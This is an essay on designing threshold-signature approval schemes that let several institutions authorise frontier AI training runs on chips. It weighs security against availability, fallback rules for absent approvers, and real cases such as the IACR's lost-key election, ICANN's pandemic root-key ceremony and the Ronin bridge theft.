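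The table also understates the risk from A. A developer will always sign its own application, so A is never absent and an attacker there doesn't have to steal its signature. A 3-of-5 rule therefore requires only two signatures from the other four, and the chance that enough of them are compromised is 2.3 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 430. That is 30 times the figure in the table. For 4-of-5, the chance rises to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 32,000. Giving A a key therefore adds nothing to the check on A, though it stops others from approving a run in A's name.

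### When approvers fail together

The probabilities so far apply only if approvers fail independently. Real approvers may share software, a location or a political loyalty, and any of these can remove most of the benefit of having five.

Suppose all five approvers use the same program to review and sign requests, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of taking control of it. The chance of a compromised quorum under 4-of-5 then rises from 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.0 × 10⁻³, more than a thousand times higher. A 3-of-3 group using the same program would face almost the same risk, because control of the program gives the attacker every signature in either group. A 3-of-3 group using three unrelated programs would be about 125 times less likely to have its quorum compromised than these five approvers.

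A shared location mostly affects availability. If B and C have their signing equipment in the same city, a long power cut there could keep both from signing. Under 4-of-5, the absence of any two approvers blocks approval, so the power cut would stop the run. A, D and E could still approve it under 3-of-5.

Political loyalty affects both security and availability, because the same government might order two approvers to sign or to stop answering. The next table uses the same 5% and 2% figures, but on the assumption that the approvers in a group are always absent together and always compromised together.

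| Groups that act together, under 4-of-5 | Chance that a quorum is present | Chance of a compromised quorum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| D with E | 94.3% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A with B and C, and D with E | 90.3% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All five | 95.0% | 2.0 × 10⁻² |

Linking just D and E makes a compromised quorum under 4-of-5 30 times more likely, and three times as likely as under 3-of-3 with independent approvers. 4-of-5 is then less secure than 3-of-3, but it still has higher availability, at 94.3% against 85.7%. If all five approvers act together, they amount to a single approver, and the number of required signatures no longer affects security or availability.

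An agreement between two states could naturally divide the five approvers into A, B and C on one side and D and E on the other. No threshold handles this division well. If the rule requires three signatures or fewer, A, B and C can approve a run without the other side. If it requires four or five, D and E can block every run by staying silent. With two blocs of any size, either the larger can approve runs alone or the smaller has a veto. Adding approvers helps only if some belong to neither bloc.

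### The IACR election of 2025

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for cryptography researchers, cancelled an election because a key had been lost. The election was to fill three director posts and four officer posts, according to the IACR's 2025 election page. Members had voted from 17 October to 16 November through Helios, an open-source system that encrypts each vote (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*).

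The three members of the IACR's election committee acted as trustees, each with part of the key material needed to decrypt the result. Gutmann (2025), *When your security is too secure*, copied the main paragraphs of the IACR's notice to a cryptography mailing list. According to the notice, all three trustees had to contribute (a 3-of-3 rule) so that two of them could not learn the outcome or read individual votes without the third. Two trustees uploaded their contributions, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key, which the notice calls "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

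The IACR annulled the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and voter list. The second vote closed 34 days after the first. Turner reports that the association moved to a 2-of-3 rule and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

heise online's *WTF* describes the new rule as a slight weakening of the system. On the illustrative figures above, it makes a compromised quorum about 150 times more likely, though that quorum would still be rare. The more definite change is that two trustees can now do exactly what the old rule was meant to prevent. They also belong to the same organisation at a high level. IACR minutes from October 2025 list all three original trustees as members of its board and Abdalla as its president. There is no sign that any of them would collude, but a designer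 couldn't treat them as fully independent.

With more trustees, the IACR could have tolerated lost keys and still prevented any two trustees from decrypting the votes. Clive Robinson proposes a 3-of-5 rule in a comment on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). Under that rule, the election would survive two lost keys. His reasoning matches the formula n ≥ 2f + a + 1 with two dishonest trustees (f = 2) and no absentees (a = 0). The IACR would need six trustees to survive two dishonest trustees who withhold their shares as well as one honest trustee who loses a key.

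Newer cryptography doesn't remove the conflict. On 22 November, an IACR news page listed a protocol by Jutla, Manohar and Roy for computing a result from secret inputs, with IACR elections among its suggested uses. It guarantees a correct result if fewer than half of the parties are malicious, but it keeps the inputs secret only if fewer than a third are. With five servers, the count would still be correct if two were malicious, but those two might be able to read the votes.

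One failed election shows that even experts can lose keys, but not how often this happens. Small individual risks also add up under an n-of-n rule. If each trustee independently had a 1% chance of losing the key each year, an annual election would fail about once every 34 years under 3-of-3 and about once every 3,400 years under 2-of-3.

Losing a signing key would do less damage than Yung's loss of a decryption key, which left nobody able to open votes that were already encrypted. A training run that lacks a signature can still start once the approver returns or the group replaces the key with one the chips accept. A release gate that keeps a finished model encrypted is closer to the IACR's case. If too many approvers lost their shares of the decryption key, and nobody had another copy of the weights, the model would be lost.

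### What a day's wait costs

With a start switch, a missing signature usually leaves chips idle. If A has booked its 40,000 chips and pays for them from the planned start date, each day of waiting wastes 960,000 chip-hours.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) compares cloud providers' advertised prices. In November 2026, the median price of an H100 was $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 when reserved in advance. Nvidia's newer B300 cost $9.32 on demand and $5.02 reserved. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a lower H100 price of $2.82, from an index that combines advertised prices with a survey of contracts.

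| Chip and price | Price per chip-hour | One idle day with 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100, SemiAnalysis index | $2.82 | $2.7 million |
| H100, reserved | $3.26 | $3.1 million |
| H100, on demand | $3.92 | $3.8 million |
| B300, reserved | $5.02 | $4.8 million |
| B300, on demand | $9.32 | $8.9 million |

The reserved price is the best one to use for A because nobody can count on finding 40,000 chips at short notice. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. At $3.26 per chip-hour, A's 13-week run would cost about $285 million, and each idle day would add 1.1% to that cost. Leaving a cluster of 100,000 B300s idle would cost about $12 million a day.

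These are rough figures. S&P Global Energy, which has begun publishing daily prices for rented AI chips, warns that differences between providers and contracts make the cost of comparable capacity hard to judge. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on data from the firm Silicon Data, puts the August price of renting an Nvidia B200 at $5.50 to $5.80 an hour. The cloud provider Nebius has charged $8.50 since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Sarı's index leaves out privately negotiated contracts, which a customer as large as A would almost certainly have.

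A could also recover some of the money by using the chips for other work, such as running its existing models for customers, in which case the table overstates the loss. But if A cares more about falling behind a competitor than about the rent, the table understates the loss.

The cost of waiting has gone up during 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that put the rise in rents since January at 35% for H100s and 120% for B200s. If rents keep rising, developers will have more reason to press for a lower threshold, or for a fallback rule when an approver is absent.

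The cost of requiring a fourth signature can be estimated from the price of delay. On the illustrative figures, moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 raises the chance of a missing quorum by 2.1 percentage points. If the wait lasts one day, at $3.1 million, the expected cost is about $67,000 per start. The change also lowers the chance of a compromised quorum by 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, so the fourth signature is worth its cost if a run started with a compromised quorum would do more than about $870 million of damage. If the wait lasts 30 days, the break-even point is about $26 billion. Governments that fear a catastrophe from frontier AI would probably accept either cost, but a developer that pays for the delay and expects no catastrophe would not. The calculation assumes that the approvers are independent. If one attack could capture all five, the fourth signature would give much less protection for the same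 cost.

A can avoid most of the loss in availability from requiring a fourth signature by asking for approval before the chips become available. Suppose it submits the request 30 days before the start date. With counted signatures, the approvers don't have to be present at the same time, so an absence delays the run only if it lasts until the start date. If four out of five absences end before then, each approver's chance of missing the deadline falls from 5% to 1%. The availability of 4-of-5 then rises from 97.7% to 99.9%, about the same as 3-of-5 without the early request.

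However, the approvers would be judging older evidence, so the approval would have to lapse if a claim in the safety case failed during those 30 days.

Requesting signatures early doesn't help when the need for one arises during the run. After a power cut, chips that use random challenges need new licences straight away. Approvers can't sign for an evaluation point in advance because the test results don't exist yet. If A has to stop after every 10²⁵ FLOP of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, it will stop nine times before the end. Waiting one day at each stop would cost about $28 million, a tenth of the rent for the whole run.

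## Absent approvers: remedies that keep the required number of signatures

Suppose A is waiting for a signature from D that hasn't arrived. D's staff may still be reading the request. D may be unreachable because of a network fault or a closed office, or it may have lost its key. It may also have decided against the run without telling anyone, perhaps because its government would rather not announce a veto.

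| Condition | Does D consent? | What would produce D's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Undecided | More time |
| Unreachable | Possibly | Another way to contact D |
| Key lost | Possibly | A backup, or a new key that the chips accept |
| Refusing in silence | No | Nothing, and the rule is working as intended |

A can't tell which row applies, so a remedy for the first three rows must also be acceptable if D is refusing. Getting the same number of consents from other approvers meets that condition, because D's refusal still has the effect it should have under the rule.

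### Why a timeout cannot tell them apart

A could give D a deadline of 72 hours. But on a network with no fixed limit on delay, a reply that D sent in the first hour might arrive in hour 73. Until then, A's records look the same as they would if D's signing machine had burned down. A program that works only from those records must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A longer deadline has the same problem, because a reply could still arrive after it.

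Acting on a timeout can still be reasonable. Suppose D takes more than three days to answer 5% of requests and has a 0.1% chance of having lost its key. After three days of silence, D is 50 times as likely to be slow as to have lost its key. If D takes more than 30 days to answer only 0.1% of requests, the two explanations are equally likely after 30 days. These odds can help A decide whether to telephone D or look for another signer, but they don't show that D consents.

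D could signal more clearly by signing a refusal, or by signing a daily message confirming that it is still reading the request. A could also ask D to sign a harmless test message, which would show that D's key works. But all of this depends on D's cooperation. If D wants to block the run quietly, it can ignore the test and appear to have lost its key.

### How ROAST finds a willing quorum

With counted signatures, A can ask everyone and use the first valid signatures to arrive, but a FROST session has to start again if one of its chosen signers drops out. Connolly and colleagues assume reliable message delivery and suggest that the surrounding software could exclude a misbehaving participant from later attempts, though this would be harsh on an approver who was only slow.

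A coordinator could instead try every possible group. A 3-of-5 rule has only ten groups of three, but if D and E are absent, just one will work. With a three-day timeout for each attempt, the coordinator could spend 27 days on the other nine. A 67-of-100 rule has about 2.9 × 10²⁶ possible groups.

ROAST, short for Robust Asynchronous Schnorr Threshold signatures, avoids both the search and the timeouts. It runs several FROST sessions at once:

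1. The coordinator invites all n approvers. Each one that is ready sends the public points for a fresh pair of nonces, and the coordinator puts it on a list of responsive signers.
2. When the list has k names, the coordinator takes those names off and opens a session with them.
3. Each signer in the session returns its contribution, along with the points for another fresh pair of nonces.
4. The coordinator checks the contribution. If it is valid, the signer goes back on the list. If it is invalid, the coordinator excludes that signer.
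5. Whenever the list has k names again, the coordinator opens another session. It leaves the earlier ones open.
6. The first session to receive all k contributions produces the signature.

Suppose A, C and D answer first under a 3-of-5 rule, so the coordinator opens a session with them. A and C return their contributions, but D goes silent. By then B has sent its nonce points and A and C are available again, so the coordinator opens a second session with A, B and C. All three reply, which approves the run. Nobody had to decide whether D was slow or gone. If D's contribution had arrived before B's, the first session would have finished instead. If it arrives afterwards, the coordinator has two valid signatures on one request, and the request number stops A from using the second to approve another run.

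The number of sessions stays small because a signer can't join a new session until it has answered the previous one, so a signer that stops responding can hold up only one. If k approvers keep answering correctly, at most n − k others can each hold up one session, so one of the first n − k + 1 sessions must finish. The maximum is three sessions under a 3-of-5 rule and 34 under 67-of-100. Sedghighadikolaei and Yavuz report that a test of the 67-of-100 case took three seconds. *ROAST in Rust* (Schacher, 2024) reports that another version, built at the University of Bern, was slower than plain FROST but much more robust.

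Three seconds is the time for computers to exchange messages. Officials might need weeks to read the request before they let their computers respond.

ROAST also never lowers k. Each session has k signers, and the chip checks the result against the same public key as before. Arch Network's *Understanding ROAST* explains that a threshold of honest signers still has to take part. If B, D and E are all absent under a 3-of-5 rule, ROAST can't produce a signature until at least one of them returns.

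The coordinator can still stop the work, but several approvers could each run one, so that a single failure would not block the approval.

### Spare approvers

If five approvers are often too few, the designer can name a sixth, F, in advance. With counted signatures, the manufacturer would put F's public key in the table on every chip before delivery. With a divided key, the approvers would only need to compute one more share. In the earlier example, where f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x² modulo 17, F's share would be f(6) = 5.

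F could be a full member, which would change the rule from 4-of-5 to 4-of-6. Or F could be E's deputy, so that either could sign but their two signatures would count as one. The figures below use the same illustrative 5% and 2% chances as before.

| Rule | Chance that a quorum is present | Chance of a compromised quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-5 | 97.7% | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4-of-5, with F as E's deputy | 98.6% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
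| 4-of-6 | 99.8% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Making F a full member cuts the chance of a missing quorum to a tenth of what it was, but triples the chance of a compromised one because the number of four-key sets a thief could use rises from 5 to 15. It also makes conflicting approvals easier because the minimum overlap between two quorums of four falls from three members to two.

If E refuses a request, A can take it to the deputy, F. The chip has no record of E's refusal and will accept F's signature. E could publish its refusal on a list that F has to check before signing, but this works only if F respects the list. F should also be independent of A, and its loyalties matter as much as E's. If E is the international body and F is an agency of B's government, B's side gains a vote when E is absent.

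Some systems use the spare party only for recovery. Sedghighadikolaei and Yavuz describe a scheme for holding cryptocurrency in which any two of three parties can sign and the third stays offline until the others need it. An offline key share is harder to steal over a network, but its holder may lose it years before anyone notices.

### Several officers inside one approver

An approver that depends on one official will be absent whenever that official is ill or on holiday. B could give three officers the means to sign on its behalf. It would still count as one approver, so the number of institutions that must consent would not change.

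If each officer is independently absent 5% of the time and compromised 2% of the time, the effect depends on how many officers B requires.

| B's internal rule | Chance that B is absent | Chance that B is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 5% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Letting any one of the three officers sign almost eliminates absences but nearly triples the risk of theft. A 2-of-3 rule reduces both compared with relying on a single officer. If all five approvers adopted it, a 4-of-5 quorum would be present 99.95% of the time. Real officers are much less independent than this figure assumes, because they share a building, a computer network and a director who can give them all the same order. Extra officers would not help if a government cut off contact or a director forbade all three to sign.

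When the chip counts separate signatures, B's officers can hold shares of B's private key and use FROST to produce an ordinary signature. This is harder if B's signature is itself part of a larger threshold signature. *Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures* (2026) examines a similar case in a Bitcoin payment system. The group has to commit to a nonce in the first round, but different members may be present for the second, and with FROST they would produce a different nonce from the one the group committed to. The proposed design therefore needs a nonce that members who were offline in the first round can still produce. The nonce must also change whenever the message to be signed changes the challenge, because using one nonce with two challenges would expose the key.

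### Backed-up keys

A backup helps only with a lost key, such as the one that ended the IACR's election. It doesn't add an approver or change the rule, but it gives a thief a second place to steal the key from. A copy that E leaves with A or the chip manufacturer is worse, because whoever holds it can sign as E. E could use Shamir's method to split the backup among three of its own vaults, so that a thief would have to break into two of them.

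Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *SoK*, compare 77 systems for recovering keys, mostly from cryptocurrency. They find that recovery tends to move trust to someone else, and that features meant to prevent lockouts also create routes for abuse. They distinguish restoring the old secret from giving its owner control through a new one. In their overlapping categories, 34 systems recover an original private key and 20 recover signing authority.

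The distinction matters when E can't find the device that held its key, because someone may have stolen it. If E restores the same key from a backup, E can sign again, but so can any thief. A new key would shut the thief out once every chip had the updated table. E should therefore use the backup to keep a run going only if it is confident that nobody else has the lost copy.

Becerra Sanchez and colleagues also find that few designs adequately specify what happens after recovery, and that only three of the 77 entries include a user study. The evidence that the cryptography works is much stronger than the evidence that people will use it correctly in an emergency.

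### Approvals signed ahead of time

If D knows that its office will close for four weeks, it can sign four weekly licences in advance. This works with licences that use serial numbers, but not with licences that must be signed in response to a fresh challenge. It also works better with counted signatures than with FROST, because FROST signers can prepare nonces early, but D can't compute its contribution until it knows who else will sign.

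D's signatures can't reflect anything that happens after it leaves. On A's 13-week run, four weeks of licences cover nearly a third of the training. If A holds them, D has in effect approved all four weeks at once. If C holds them and releases one a week, C can stop releasing them after a bad test result, but D is relying on C to judge well and to keep the licences secure.

This is still safer than lending C D's key. A thief who broke into C's office would get at most four licences for a known run, but with D's key the thief could sign any request until the chips stopped accepting the key.

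### The root-key ceremonies and the pandemic

In 2020, the managers of the root key for the Domain Name System (DNS) used advance signing and borrowed credentials together. The DNS translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Signatures let computers detect forged translations, and the root key is at the top of the chain of trust behind those signatures. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, normally uses the root key in a ceremony every three months.

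According to Davies's *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020), the key is kept at two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Trusted community representatives from around the world help activate the hardware under an m-of-n rule. The Culpeper site had seven representatives and a normal minimum of three, according to ICANN's *Minutes* (2020), so it had enough spare approvers for up to four to be absent.

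Travel restrictions threatened to keep away more than that. The ceremony due on 23 April 2020 was at Culpeper, and only three of its seven representatives lived in the United States. On 16 April ICANN's board approved four options, in order of preference:

| Option | Who would attend | When ICANN would move on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The usual participants, including at least three representatives | If the ceremony could not reliably take place as scheduled |
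| B | Three US-based representatives, on another date | If it could not take place by 8 May |
| C | Staff based in Los Angeles, without the required representatives in person | If it could not take place by 19 June |
| D | Nobody, and ICANN would suspend signing | No further option |

ICANN expected signature checks to begin failing in July without a new ceremony. Option D would have required a worldwide campaign to get network operators to switch off their checks, with a high risk of outages. Staff expected to need Option C. The board acknowledged that this option breached the usual expectations but was within the disaster procedure.

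IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that the ceremony was held on the original date, but in El Segundo. Four representatives had sent in the keys to their safe-deposit boxes, and staff acted as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). Different staff members received these keys separately so that nobody held them all, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020). Only seven people were in the room. The representatives followed by video, and ICANN streamed the proceedings publicly. The plan also included a third-party auditor and publication of the recordings.

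The ceremony produced enough signatures to cover nine months instead of three, so ICANN did not need another ceremony in 2020. It planned to hold the extra signatures and release them to the root zone operator on the normal schedule.

The staff had enough credentials, but everyone using them worked for the organisation that the representatives were meant to watch. Myasoedov (2020), responding to an earlier version of the plan, warned that using credentials without their owners present "will shatter confidence in TCR model" (TCR stands for trusted community representative). A reply from the operator's side, in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, argued that trust should rest on several overlapping controls and not on the representatives alone. Both points have some merit, since the public stream and the auditor made misuse easier to detect, but an absent representative could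 no longer prevent it by leaving with the credential.

The equivalent for a training run would be B, D and E sending their keys to three employees of A. The chip would count enough signatures, but A would control all of them. Nine months of advance signing would also be riskier than it was for ICANN. A root-key ceremony performs a routine task whose correct output is known beforehand, whereas the approvers of a training run may learn something in the second month that would have made them refuse.

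### Replacing key shares

If E is never coming back, the others need to replace it. If the key is divided among the approvers, a quorum can give the replacement, F, a share without rebuilding the key or updating the chips.

In the earlier example, A, B and C hold the shares 2, 3 and 14, and their Lagrange weights are 3, −3 and 1. Each hides its own share in a new random polynomial:

- A: 2 + 6x + 8x²
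- B: 3 + 4x + 9x²
- C: 14 + 9x + x²

Each sends every member of the new group the value of its polynomial at that member's number. F, with x = 6, receives 3 from A, 11 from B and 2 from C. It multiplies them by the weights and adds the results: 3 × 3 − 3 × 11 + 1 × 2 = −22, or 12 modulo 17. That is F's share. The other members do the same, and the new shares all lie on

3 × (A's polynomial) − 3 × (B's) + 1 × (C's) = 11 + 15x + 15x² (mod 17).

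The key is still 11.

| Member | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 16 |
| C | 14 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 5 |
| E | 15 | None |
| F | None | 12 |

A dishonest member could spoil the result by sending inconsistent values. *Scalable Multi-domain Trust Infrastructures for Segmented Networks* (Grierson, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard check in which each sender publishes the coefficients of its polynomial, each multiplied by the public point G. Recipients can use these to test their values without learning the polynomial, and to test whether the sender started from its real share.

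Combined with the new shares of A and B, E's old share gives 16 instead of the key, 11. But the old shares still work with one another. If a thief obtains E's old share, 15, and finds A's and B's old shares, 2 and 3, on discarded machines, the thief can combine them to recover the key and sign anything.

The members therefore have to destroy their old shares. E may not cooperate, but under a 3-of-5 rule it is enough if any three of the original holders destroy theirs, because the two remaining shares are too few to sign. In general, at least n − k + 1 holders must delete their shares, the same number as in a blocking set. They have to delete every copy, including backups kept in case of loss, and nobody can prove that no secret copy exists. If the members doubt one another, creating a new key and updating the chips would be safer than issuing new shares of the old key.

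Replacement also gives a quorum power over the membership. A, B and C could declare E lost when it is only slow, and give its place to an ally. They gain nothing immediately, since under 3-of-5 they can already approve any run, but the ally could supply the third signature if one of them later objected. An attacker who wanted E out could try to cut its connection until the others replaced it. Before replacing an approver, the group could require a signed resignation, or several failed attempts to reach it through different channels. Neither safeguard would help if enough approvers were already absent to prevent a quorum, because replacement itself needs one.

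### How a cloud service treats inactive approvers

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a working example of checking for absent approvers before their approval is needed. Its multi-party approval service lets a customer require several people to approve a sensitive operation, such as giving access to an isolated backup. For access to these backups, AWS requires a team of 3 to 20 approvers and at least two approvals.

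According to AWS's *Team health for Multi-party approval*, a team can become "unhealthy" if one of its approvers has not responded to a request in the last 90 days. The administrator receives a monthly report of teams with inactive approvers, but the service does not lower the threshold. The administrator can propose new members, but the existing team must approve the change, according to AWS's *UpdateApprovalTeam*. The team has 24 hours to approve it, and new members then have up to 24 more to accept their invitations. If too few approve, or a new member declines, the update fails and the old team remains.

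Ninety days would be too slow for A, whose entire run takes 91. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test approvals that show whether approvers are active and reachable, so an administrator no longer has to wait for a real request to find out who is missing. The approvers of training runs could hold a similar drill every month. These drills would need a separate message format that no chip accepts as a licence. Otherwise, an attacker could present a real request as a drill and collect valid signatures, much as Bybit's signers approved a transfer they had misread.

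Restoring an approver's access can be another way to steal a vote. Someone who can reset an approver's password may be able to log in and vote in that person's name. To stop administrators from doing this, AWS began in February 2026 to require a six-digit code sent to the approver's registered email address (AWS, 2026). The approver has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. For chip approvals, anyone who can replace an approver's lost key without the consent of a quorum could steal a vote in the same way.

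A team that has lost too many members can't approve its own repair. AWS's *Troubleshooting* treats a team with too few active approvers as a separate recovery problem. AWS could help such a team recover because it runs the accounts and the software. For a training chip, the nearest equivalent is the manufacturer, which could sign new firmware with a different list of approvers. A manufacturer that can do this when three of the five approvers have vanished can also do it when all five are present and refusing to approve.

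## Absent approvers: remedies that change who must sign

A manufacturer's firmware key is the crudest way around an absent approver, because it lets one company decide alone. Milder fallback rules lower the number of signatures required after a deadline, treat silence as consent, let one approver sign for another, remove a silent member, or give someone emergency powers. All of them allow a run to start without consent that the main rule requires. How much this weakens protection depends largely on who can cause the absence.

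### Lowering the threshold after a deadline

Suppose the 3-of-5 rule becomes 2-of-5 once a request has waited 14 days. If each approver independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that an attacker controls at least two of the five is

1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 3.8 × 10⁻³,

or 1 in 260. That is about fifty times the 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ for three of the five. An attacker who can trigger the fallback has no need to satisfy the main rule, so against that attacker the system is only as strong as the fallback, plus a two-week wait.

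How hard the rule is to trigger depends on its wording. If it takes effect whenever fewer than three signatures arrive within 14 days, an attacker with two keys doesn't have to silence anyone. C, D and E could all refuse, and the chips would still start on day 15 with two signatures. A safer version counts signed refusals as answers and takes effect only if fewer than three approvers answer within the 14 days. The attacker then has to keep C, D and E silent the whole time, because a single refusal would be the third answer.

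If the attacker manages this with probability s, the chance of a false approval is about

7.8 × 10⁻⁵ + 3.8 × 10⁻³ × s.

The first term covers attackers with three or more keys, and the second covers those with exactly two.

| Chance of silencing the other three (s) | Chance of a false approval | Compared with no fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | About the same |
| 2% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 times |
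| 10% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 times |
| 100% | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 50 times |

The first row is roughly the chance that three approvers, each absent 5% of the time, are all absent at once by coincidence. An attacker who can only wait for that to happen gains almost nothing from the fallback. For an attacker who can cut the approvers' connections, or a government that can order several agencies to stop answering, the chance may be much closer to the one in the last row.

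The developer, A, signs its own request, so under 2-of-5 it needs only one more signature. There is a 7.8% chance that at least one of the other four approvers is compromised, compared with a 0.23% chance that at least two are.

An approver can also feign absence. Suppose D and E really are away and B is ready to sign. If C, the auditor that A pays, refuses, its refusal is the third answer and the run can't start. If C doesn't reply, A and B can approve the run on day 15 without C having signed anything. The fallback may also make A better off if D stays away, whereas under the plain rule A has a strong reason to help D back online.

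A chip in A's data centre can't safely apply such a rule by itself. Refusals would reach it through a network that A controls, so A could block them all by unplugging a cable. Somebody outside A would have to collect the answers and certify that too few had arrived. A thief could then try to steal the certifier's key, which is the kind of new route for abuse that Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found in key-recovery systems.

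A fallback improves availability only slightly when the main rule is already 3-of-5. If each approver is absent 5% of the time, about one request in 860 lacks a quorum under 3-of-5, compared with one in 33,000 under 2-of-5, and many of those absences would end within the 14 days. The case for a fallback is stronger under a strict rule such as 3-of-3, where 14.3% of requests lack a quorum.

A fallback is still no easier to exploit than the same low threshold applied from the first day. If a 4-of-5 rule drops to 3-of-5 after two weeks, the fourth signature still protects against anyone who can't cause an absence. Someone who can cause one needs only three signatures but has to wait two weeks. A designer could therefore choose the weakest rule that would be acceptable permanently, make it the fallback, and require more signatures in normal use. A 2-of-5 rule would be a poor choice for training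 runs because A and any one ally could start whatever they liked.

### Counting silence as consent

Another remedy is to count an approver that misses the deadline as having signed. Three approvers must then refuse in order to stop a run, where previously three had to sign to start it. A won't object to its own request, so three of the other four must refuse. If D and E are away, B and C can't block the run even if both think it is dangerous.

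If each of the four approvers is absent 5% of the time, at least two are away for 1.4% of requests, or about one in 70. The check fails on those requests without a stolen key or any other attack. An attacker could cause the same failure just by keeping two offices from replying.

A different version lets any single refusal block the run. Absence alone could then let a dangerous run through only if all four approvers were away, which happens about once in 160,000 requests if their absences are independent. But this gives every approver a veto, and it assumes that somebody reads the request. An overworked regulator would approve everything by doing nothing, and the record would look the same as if it had studied every plan and found no problems.

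Treating silence as approval is more reasonable for small decisions that the approvers can reopen later than for training runs, because an objection can't remove a model once the run has finished. For example, if A replaces a few failed chips and logs the change, C could have a week to object, and inspectors could still check the replacements afterwards.

### Delegation and the Ronin theft

An approver that expects to be away may authorise another to sign in its place. If D delegates to B, the rule still requires three signatures, but B can supply two of them, so A and B alone can approve a run. On the same 2% figure, and assuming A's signature is already given, delegation raises the chance that an attacker can complete a quorum from 0.23% to 2.1%, about nine times as high.

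A forgotten delegation contributed to the theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022. Sky Mavis built Ronin, a blockchain (a public record of transactions kept by many computers), for its game Axie Infinity. The bridge held assets that players had moved to Ronin from the larger Ethereum blockchain. Nine computers called validators approved transfers, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine.

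According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis was struggling with a large number of users in November 2021 and asked the Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions. The DAO, the game's community organisation, ran another of the validators. It put Sky Mavis on a list of parties allowed to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed Sky Mavis from the list.

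The attackers deceived a Sky Mavis employee, used that person's access to enter the company's systems, and gained control of its four validators. They obtained the fifth signature, the DAO's, through a Sky Mavis server that handled transactions without charging users a fee. On 23 March they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in two withdrawals. Ronin says the FBI attributed the attack to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

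The rule still required five signatures, but attackers could now get all five by breaking into one company. Before the delegation, the same intrusion would have left them one signature short. The DAO had not been absent in the usual sense, and the delegation was a convenience during a busy period, which may be why nobody treated removing it as urgent.

Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft on 29 March, after a user could not withdraw funds. On A's 40,000 chips, the same six-day delay in noticing a stolen quorum would allow about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, a third of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

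Fortune also reported that Sky Mavis planned to require eight of the nine signatures. That would have stopped an attacker who had only five signatures, but any two absent validators could then block every withdrawal. At the illustrative 5% absence rate, too few validators would be available 7% of the time instead of 0.003%. The company was also adding validators. It had 11 by the time of its postmortem and aimed for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. More validators help against this kind of attack only if other organisations run them.

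A delegation for training runs could expire automatically. D could sign a message that lets E act for it on one numbered request and states the computing limit and an expiry date. If the chips have no reliable clock, the message could specify a fixed range of licence numbers instead of an expiry date. The chips should also reject any delegation that gives one approver, or one bloc of approvers, enough votes to reach the threshold alone. For this they would need a list of each bloc's members, which somebody would have to keep current.

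### Removing a silent member

Permanently removing D doesn't by itself make approval easier. If 3-of-5 becomes 3-of-4, three approvers must still sign, and there are fewer to choose from. Removal unblocks a run only if someone replaces D or the threshold also falls.

*Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2018) addresses the dilemma the IACR faced in its election, but for shared cryptocurrency wallets. It proposes a signing rule that changes only when a member has demonstrably disappeared.

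Zhang and colleagues warn that an intuitive change to the signing rule can take away a remaining member's rights. Suppose decisions need a majority of four people, which means three signatures, and one person disappears. All three remaining members must now sign, so each has a veto. If the rule changes to a majority of those three, only two signatures are needed, and two members can overrule the third. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow a change only if the new rule requires the consent of every member who is still present.

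If C, D and E all disappeared from the 3-of-5 group, this principle would require both A and B to sign. A 2-of-5 fallback would instead let any two of the five act, even though the other three might just be slow to respond.

With a divided key, outsiders might never find out that the threshold had changed. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for sharing a secret among a group whose membership changes often, including an efficient way to change how many shares it takes to recover the secret. If the approvers used something similar, they could lower the threshold from three shares to two without updating every chip, as they would have to if the chips counted signatures instead.

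### Paralysis Proofs

D can show that it is present by signing a test message, but proving that D is absent is much harder because the people who want to remove it may be blocking its replies. A Paralysis Proof is a public record that D received a challenge through a channel nobody could block and did not answer within a fixed time.

Zhang and colleagues designed it for shared Bitcoin wallets, with the Bitcoin blockchain as the channel. Anyone can post a message to the blockchain, the message appears within a predictable time, and nobody can delete it later. They also use an enclave, an area of a processor protected by confidential computing, to hold a signing key and run a program.

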